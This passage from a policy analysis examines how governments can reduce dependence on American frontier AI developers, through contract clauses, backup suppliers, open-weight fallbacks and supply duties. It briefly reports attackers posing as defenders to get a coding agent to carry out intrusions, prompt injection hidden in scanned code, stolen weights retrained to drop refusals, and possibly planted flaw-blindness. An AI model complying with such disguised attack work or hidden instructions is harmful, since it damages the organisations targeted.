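Among states that host no leading AI company, the Netherlands has the most powerful asset. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. American AI developers depend on both companies. A Dutch halt to exports would take effect slowly, because machines already delivered would keep running for some time, and it would hurt ASML at once and chip buyers everywhere soon afterward. The machines also contain American parts, which gives the United States some legal control over where they go. Dutch control over chip equipment is a good reason for the United States to stay on friendly terms with the Netherlands, but it would have been no use in a dispute that lasted 18 days.

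Foreign customers are a more ordinary source of leverage. Anthropic said in 2025 that nearly 80 percent of consumer use of Claude came from outside the United States, though the share of revenue may differ. If foreign customers leave, the developers lose business first and then have to persuade officials who lose nothing directly. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton business school quoted by Nolan, thought that unilateral control might increase American leverage in the short term but push allies to reduce their dependence over the longer term. Farrell and Newman made a similar prediction about finance.

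The European Union can also regulate. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to demand information about general-purpose models, test them, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are better suited to obtaining information and safeguards than to securing access, because they do not let anyone compel an American company to supply a model, and restricting a model would take it away from European defenders too.

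Britain's particular asset is its skill in testing AI models. Developers give its AI Security Institute early access to new models partly because the institute's results are credible. This helps British officials learn important facts about the models early. But the access is voluntary, and it would be much less useful if the US government told developers to test only in the United States.

The June order covered foreign employees of American companies, and the French AI and Digital Council saw this as a chance for European, Canadian and Asian laboratories to recruit them. It admitted that France has few places where researchers can do frontier work. This is partly because French developers have less money. Mistral, the leading one, was reportedly seeking $3.5 billion in June, about 5% of what Anthropic had just raised.

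Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a London policy organization, told PoliticsHome that Britain must build critical technologies on which other countries depend. In Emerson's terms, this would give the stronger side more reason to value the relationship. Another of Emerson's remedies is for weaker parties to join together. Chatham House's *In the face of growing AI cyber threats* (2026) argues that earlier cyber crises showed that middle-sized powers are stronger together. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed pooling computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and Britain.

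Joint bargaining is vulnerable because the members start from different positions. Britain would be risking its early access to models for the benefit of countries that have none. Washington can also restore service to one country or company at a time, as it did with the approved list in June, and so reward whoever leaves the coalition first. A joint position is more likely to hold if it asks for terms such as published criteria and a minimum notice period, which would not take away any member's present privileges.

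### Is the fear overstated?

Skeptics can reasonably point out that American developers need foreign customers, that a permanent ban would hand those customers to Chinese competitors, and that the government lifted the June order within three weeks. A CEPA commentary argued that European and Asian buyers were already looking for less erratic suppliers. Export limits on software also tend to fail. American restrictions on strong encryption had largely collapsed by 2000 as the knowledge spread. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor quoted by Nolan, questioned whether a gap of a few percentage points in capability justifies an all-out race, which she thought mainly served the companies selling the technology.

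Woodward and Rogoyski accept much of this, but reply that a control can do harm for months before it fails, and that officials tend to reuse a tool once it has worked. They also point out that Anthropic's commercial interests did not prevent the June order.

Foreign revenue protects access to some models better than others. Cutting off a product that millions of foreigners pay for is expensive, and when that happened, Washington moved quickly to end it. A restricted cyber model reaches only a few hundred organizations, so denying it to foreigners costs the developer little. A long, complete loss of American AI is therefore unlikely, but foreign states could quite plausibly lose access to the newest cyber models, which would affect their red teams first.

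### China and its developers

China is the other host state, and its developers are much less able to refuse their government. A 2017 law requires Chinese organizations to support state intelligence work. Since 2023, developers have also had to file their models with regulators and pass a security assessment before offering many kinds of AI service to the Chinese public, a requirement close to the licensing that President Trump's June 2 order ruled out. Anthropic sued the US government twice in one day and won one of the cases. Ant Group, a Chinese financial company, instead apologized to investors and restructured after regulators stopped its record share sale in November 2020, two days before trading was due to begin.

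These facts show what Beijing can do, but not how often it uses its powers over AI developers or whether its security agencies get models that the public never sees. Open publication also removes one source of conflict. A Chinese military unit can run a published model on its own machines without the developer's consent, so there would be little reason for a dispute over contract terms like the Pentagon's with Anthropic.

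Published Chinese models are the obvious fallback for other states if an American order cuts off their access to American ones. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026) predicted that the June cutoff would push some countries toward them. But China could use its export licensing rules to hold back later models, because the list of technologies that need a license has included some kinds of AI since 2020. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest that an attack on Chinese interests by someone using a Chinese model might be enough to change China's policy.

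Washington could also restrict the Chinese open-weight models that allied governments might keep as a backup. In July, after reports that the United States was considering limits on these models, a letter on behalf of 179 company founders and members protested the idea. Two days later, Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign it and were arguing the opposite that week, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The founders' letter proposed treating a service run from China more strictly than a published model running on local machines. Without a distinction like this, an allied government could keep a Chinese model in case a US order cut off its American ones, only for a second order to make it unlawful for its American contractors and cloud providers to run the backup.

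## How can a government reduce its dependence, and at what cost?

The United States can cut its allies off from American models, but its own agencies depend on companies that might refuse them. President Trump tried to solve that problem mainly through contracts in NSPM-11, a memorandum he signed on June 5, 2026. Any government with the money can also buy from several developers, run models on its own machines or train its own staff. Imposing legal duties on developers is an option mostly for the states where they are based.

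### Contract terms

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) requires the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and other bodies that run national security systems to ensure that no company or adversary can stop, degrade or materially change an AI system that American forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. They may do this "through contractual clauses or other means". They must also end contracts, as far as the law allows, with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, including subcontractors. An agency head can waive this requirement for up to a year when national security requires it, but must report the waiver to two White House advisers within 30 days.

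Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* pointed out that the waiver would let the NSA keep using Mythos while the government shut Anthropic out elsewhere.

A clause like this is easy to write but hard to enforce. Ending the contract takes the model away from the agency, which is the harm the clause should prevent, so the threat is believable only if the agency has an alternative supplier. In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Michael Horowitz, who worked on AI policy at the Pentagon, asked how the country would benefit from losing the talent and technology of a leading AI company.

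Whether the clause can bind a developer depends on where the model runs. Anthropic says it has no "kill switch" for copies the Pentagon has installed, according to Axios' *Anthropic* (2026), so for those copies the clause only puts in writing a technical limit that already exists. With hosted access, the company runs the machines and can always stop them. The rule covers what a company is able to do, so a promise not to stop them would not satisfy it as written. The agency would have to move the work to machines the developer cannot reach or settle for the promise.

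Updates are even harder to secure by contract. In an April order, the D.C. Circuit asked how Anthropic could affect its models before or after "the models, or updates to them, are delivered". A no-change clause protects the version the government already has, but it does not oblige the developer to deliver the next version or to ensure that it will do the same work. An agency that refused every update it mistrusted would soon have an outdated model, so the clause protects the government for roughly the useful life of one version. Longer protection needs terms that NSPM-11 does not spell out, such as a promise to sell the government each new version when other customers get it and to keep the old one running while staff test the replacement.

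The clause could also delay repairs. If a developer learned that attackers could hijack a deployed model by hiding instructions in the code it scans, the developer would need federal approval before fixing or withdrawing the model. An approval desk that answers within hours would remove most of this danger, but it would need staff at night and on weekends.

Little of this has appeared in public contracts. In June Jessica Tillipman, a procurement specialist at George Washington University, told Breaking Defense that the government would have to carry out the policy contract by contract, and that she was waiting to see the wording of a clause. Agencies had until October 3 to update their buying procedures, but the government does not appear to have published such a clause. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) reports that the AI guidance the Pentagon sent its acquisition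 leaders in October concerned two other presidential aims, "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".

### Buying from several developers

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Anthropic, told reporters in September that the Pentagon had been wrong to rely on a single model, regardless of the dispute, because any model can fall behind. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reports that about 90 percent of the department's classified AI work had moved to other developers by then. The Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products by early October, according to a BBC story relayed by the Korean news site iNews24 (2026). That was more than seven months after the designation and over a month after the department's own target, because so many systems contained Claude. An agency that only scans code could switch much faster,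 but one that has built a model into its other systems should expect the switch to take months.

*Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform added Grok and ChatGPT to Gemini on August 31, so it now offers models from three developers. Michael said that military users liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude, though he was hardly neutral. Another official told Vincent that a task that took 20 minutes with Claude at home took four hours on government systems. Staff could not build agents on GenAI.mil, and other programs could not send it work. A weekly scan of 400 repositories would need other programs to connect to the models, so the site's three chatbots may not give a network defender a real alternative.

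Keeping a second supplier ready to take over costs money every year. Suppose the agency in the worked example also sends 40 of its 400 weekly scans to a second developer, at the Mythos price of about $500 each. This costs about $1 million a year and keeps the connection, the security approval and the staff's skills current. In a six-week stoppage, the second supplier would save the agency about 2,343 scans. If such a stoppage has a 10 percent chance of happening in any year, the second supplier saves an average of 234 scans a year, at about $4,400 each, almost nine times the normal price.

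The duplicate scans can also reveal unannounced changes in the first model and sometimes catch flaws it missed. Having a rival ready lowers the price the first supplier can demand, as in the earlier hold-up example. The cost is probably still too high for a town's water company, but it is low for an agency that guards military networks.

Two developers may also share a point of failure. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (Grogan, 2026) describes the American industry as two blocs, with Microsoft's cloud behind OpenAI and the Amazon and Google clouds behind Anthropic. Google also develops Gemini, so an agency that uses Claude through Google's cloud and keeps Gemini in reserve could lose both in one outage.

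| Main model | Backup | What they still share |
|---|---|---|
| Claude on Google's cloud | Gemini on Google's cloud | Cloud, chips, host state |
| Claude on Amazon's cloud | ChatGPT on Microsoft's cloud | Chip factories, host state |
| Any American hosted model | Open-weight model on the agency's own machines | Chip factories |

Government rules can also narrow the choice of vendors. *Harden It or Ship It*, an analysis by the law firm Ward & Berry, notes that the administration faults its predecessor for relying on single vendors, yet its own early-access scheme for the most capable models favors a small group of established developers. The Pentagon also left itself one fewer frontier developer to choose from when it excluded Anthropic.

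### Holding a developer's weights

A government can also hold a closed model's weights on its own machines. The Pentagon came close to this with Claude, although its copies ran on other companies' platforms. Grogan argues that a government with the weights no longer depends on the developer's policies, finances or security-cleared staff. That is true of the version it already has. Grogan also claims that open models have reached frontier performance, which would make access to the next closed version less important, but the British and American tests in July found a wide gap in cyber skills between open and frontier models.

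A government that hosts its own copy of a frontier model has to pay for security as well as machines, because the model's weights could be stolen. A foreign intelligence service that took them could use the model for its own attacks and train it to stop refusing harmful requests. The government will need vetted staff and computers with no outside connection, and the developer will want a say in who guards the building.

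The file is also of limited use without the legal right to change it. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* explains that the Pentagon needs intellectual property rights from its contractors to modify and upgrade military AI systems. Without those rights, its staff are not allowed to retrain their copy when attackers' methods change. A developer whose value lies in its models will charge heavily for the rights or refuse to sell them. Buyers of ordinary software have long used a cheaper compromise called escrow, in which a third party keeps the code and hands it over if the supplier goes bankrupt.

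Sending a model's weights to a foreign ministry is the clearest kind of export, so it may need Washington's permission. Washington has a reason to refuse, because no American order could switch off the copy once it was delivered. Escrow with an American third party would not help, since the same export law would bind that party.

### An open-weight fallback

A government does not need the developer's agreement to keep a copy of an open-weight model. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that organizations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably from different host states, plus one regularly tested open-weight fallback. They want the weights stored locally, with enough computing power to run them, because a company that hosts open models can withdraw its service as easily as a closed developer can. Their cost estimates for states without frontier developers are rough, order-of-magnitude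 figures.

| What the state buys | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Domestic machines that run open-weight or licensed models for government and critical infrastructure | Tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars |
| An open-weight model retrained for national languages or needs | Under $10 million per model |
| Independent testing and skilled staff | Tens of millions of dollars a year |
| Control over data and the legal power to audit AI systems | Modest, mostly legal work |

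The hardware for one large model is a small part of the cost in the first row. Moonshot recommends running Kimi K3 on 64 or more AI chips linked together. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a cluster of 100,000 chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion, or $30,000 to $50,000 a chip. At that price, 64 chips would cost about $2 million to $3 million. They would draw around 100 kilowatts. A small buyer would probably pay more per chip, and one such installation could serve only a limited number of users. In a national cutoff, ministries, hospitals and power companies would all turn to the fallback in the same week, and the larger estimate covers the capacity to serve them.

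Nearly half of the companies that answered a survey of founders backed by Y Combinator, an American startup investor, ran most of their live work on open models. Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2 in an emergency in July was closer to what a government would face. A fallback that staff have never used for real work could fail for mundane reasons, such as an expired permission or a missing connection to the code. An agency could find such problems by running one week's scans through the fallback every few months and comparing the flaws it finds with the usual model's results.

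The best open models are Chinese, so the limits that Washington considered in July would weaken this fallback. Supporters of limits point out that anyone can train away an open model's safeguards, that nobody can recall it after release, and that criminals already use such models because they are cheap. They also worry that a foreign developer could have trained its model to overlook certain flaws, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

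The companies that opposed limits argued that putting the best capabilities behind a few closed models creates single points of failure that outsiders cannot inspect. The founders' group wanted safeguards based on a model's abilities, its users and how they run it, not on whether its developer published the weights. Both sides had commercial interests, since many opponents build on open models or sell the machines that run them, while OpenAI and Anthropic sell closed ones. For a defender, the case against a ban is stronger, because attackers would ignore it. Planted behavior remains a fair worry, but an agency can reduce the risk by having a second model recheck part of the fallback's work.

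Ward & Berry see a conflict between open models and NSPM-11, because anyone may modify and redistribute the models, while the memorandum requires federal approval for material changes. The conflict looks smaller for a copy on an agency's own servers. Outsiders can alter their own copies but not the agency's, which is a stronger guarantee than a hosted model offers. The harder problem is that any government could forbid its contractors to use the model. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise planners to assume that a policy change could make any particular open model unavailable, and to keep weights they obtained lawfully.

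### Skill and models inside government

All of these arrangements need people who can judge and run the models. Britain's AI Security Institute is the best-known government team that can do so. Good staff can also reduce the need for the best model by limiting what each account can open and dividing networks into separate parts, so that an undiscovered flaw does less harm. Woodward and Rogoyski think that for a state with few resources, a pound spent on basic security almost certainly buys more protection today than one spent on training a model.

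The main difficulty in hiring AI experts is pay, because frontier developers want the same people. NSPM-11 calls for a reserve of outside AI experts whom agencies could call on as needed. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026) notes that the administration has not explained how the reserve would work and asks whether joining it will become an expectation of doing business with the Pentagon. Many of the experts would presumably come from the companies agencies want to depend on less.

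A government could go further and build its own models. NSPM-11 allows agencies to develop AI internally where security or an agency's mission rules out a commercial product. It also directs officials to plan high-security computing centers and a test range by early September, if Congress provides the money. The energy secretary is to apply AI to national security through the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data. Genesis was designed for scientific research, and its partners include Anthropic, Google, NVIDIA and OpenAI. It adds to the government's computing resources and skills, but mostly in cooperation with its current suppliers.

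Few states could train their own frontier model. The research group Epoch AI, whose figures Woodward and Rogoyski cite, found that the cost of a frontier model's final training run had grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020. At that rate, a state that could just afford a $300 million frontier run in 2026 would need about $3.7 billion for one in 2028. The estimates are uncertain, but even at 2.4 times a year, the rate Epoch found for the period since 2016, the 2028 run would cost $1.7 billion. These figures cover only the final run. A one-gigawatt data center costs almost $40 billion, its power supply takes years to build, and much of the know-how exists only inside the leading companies.

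The European Union's plan shows the scale of the problem. The EU hopes to raise €200 billion for AI and build four or five centers with about 100,000 chips each. One American computing center, Colossus 2, already has about 550,000. Europe would also import its chips and pay roughly twice the American price for industrial electricity. In an index of national AI projects by the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank, about 70 percent had a foreign partner, usually an American one.

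Falling costs help a state that can accept an older model. The computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halves about every eight months, so a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than $10 million in 2026. A state can always build a model that matches last year's, but for security work it could usually download an equally good one for free. Control over the model's data and languages is a better reason to train a national model.

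### Duties on the developers

Requiring AI firms to supply the government would go beyond NSPM-11, under which the government's main remedy is to stop buying. The Defense Production Act may already impose part of this duty. Other essential services show the argument for it, since few people would accept a power company that could cut off a hospital during a contract dispute. The Pentagon has already insisted on a limited version. In its D.C. Circuit case, Anthropic complained that the department had required it to keep providing Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use it.

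The Pentagon took more than seven months to leave its supplier, so a six-month duty to keep supplying it would have run out too soon. A useful notice period has to last as long as the customer needs to leave, so the most dependent customers need the longest notice. The main objection is that a company can deliver the model, but the model may still refuse the work. Forcing the company to retrain it brings back the dispute over compelled speech. A permanent duty might also lead developers to avoid security work. A foreign government could write a supply duty into its own law, but an American export order would override it in practice.

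A narrower duty would guarantee access for defenders. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), by Shaun Ee and colleagues at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, calls the idea differential access. A developer would share low-risk cyber tools widely, limit stronger ones to vetted users and withhold the most dangerous by default, while still finding a way for trusted defenders to benefit from them. Anthropic and OpenAI already run similar programs, but they can change the terms. Woodward and Rogoyski want developers to maintain or prioritize access for allied cyber agencies, critical infrastructure operators and incident responders even when governments restrict everyone else. Under that rule, most of Mythos 5's users would have kept access in June.

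Someone has to decide who counts as a defender, and attackers will pose as defenders. In 2025, a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state got the company's coding agent to help with attacks by presenting the work as defensive testing. The agent did an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the hands-on work in attacks on about 30 organizations, and a few of the attacks succeeded. Careful vetting would stop many such groups, but it takes time and keeps out small organizations with poor paperwork. If the host state does the vetting, any guarantee of access for foreign defenders depends on relations between the two governments.

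Public funding is easier to arrange. The executive order of June 2 directed the White House budget office to identify money for using AI to find flaws, and ITIF's matching credits would go further. The money would help water companies and towns that cannot afford Mythos, and the government could attach conditions to it. But it would also make more organizations dependent on the same few developers, whose finances Woodward and Rogoyski consider fragile because they rely on continued investor confidence. Congress could reduce this problem by paying only for services that come with a tested substitute.

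In theory, public ownership is the strongest option, since a state does not have to bargain with a company it controls. Partial ownership is less useful. In August 2025 the United States agreed to take about 10 percent of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, without a seat on its board. The same share of an AI developer valued at close to $1 trillion would cost about $100 billion and would not let officials keep a model running. A golden share, which gives a government a veto over listed decisions, costs much less. Washington obtained one in US Steel when Japan's Nippon Steel bought the company in 2025. A golden share in a frontier AI developer could let a government veto decisions such as withdrawing from defense work.

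Full ownership would give the government the model weights and the computers, but the researchers could resign. It would also end the independence of the only party that refused the Pentagon's terms in February, which supporters would see as a benefit and civil liberties groups as a loss. Allies would be worse off because their supplier would be a foreign government.

### Ranking the measures

The table ranks the measures by how many of the five tests they improve relative to their cost. The order is a judgment, and a state with a large budget or poor relations with Washington might choose differently.

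| Measure | Tests it improves | What the government then depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Tested open-weight fallback on its own machines | Alternatives, time to switch, remote control | Chips, and whoever publishes the next open model |
| In-house skill and basic security | Importance, time to switch, who learns first | Staff whom developers can hire away |
| Several developers | Alternatives, time to switch | Shared clouds, chip factories and host state |
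| Contract terms, including a long notice period | Time to switch, remote control in part | Its own willingness to enforce them |
| Closed weights on government machines | Remote control | The developer, for every new version |
| Guaranteed access for defenders | Remote control in part | Whoever decides who is a defender |
| Public funding | Alternatives, if it pays for a second supplier | Yearly budgets |
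| Public ownership or a state-built frontier model | Alternatives or remote control, and who learns first | Enormous and growing spending |

The first two measures together help at least somewhat with all five tests, and a middle-sized state can afford them. They do not give a red team the newest model, so an agency that expects attacks from other states still needs the next four. In-house skill helps only a little with the fifth test, since a good team may find a flaw itself but cannot know what a developer has found. A duty to report, like the "first look" the NSA proposed, would address that directly, but everyone else would have to wait for the NSA.

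Some improvements also work against each other. Faster patching makes an agency depend more on the best model, as the earlier example showed. A government that replaces an American hosted model with a Chinese open one is no longer subject to the Commerce Department's letters, but it depends on Beijing continuing to allow such models to be published. Running models domestically replaces a supplier that can stop the service in an afternoon with chipmakers that can only refuse the next order. This is usually an improvement, but the new servers also need guarding and patching, and that work falls to people who already have too many flaws to fix.
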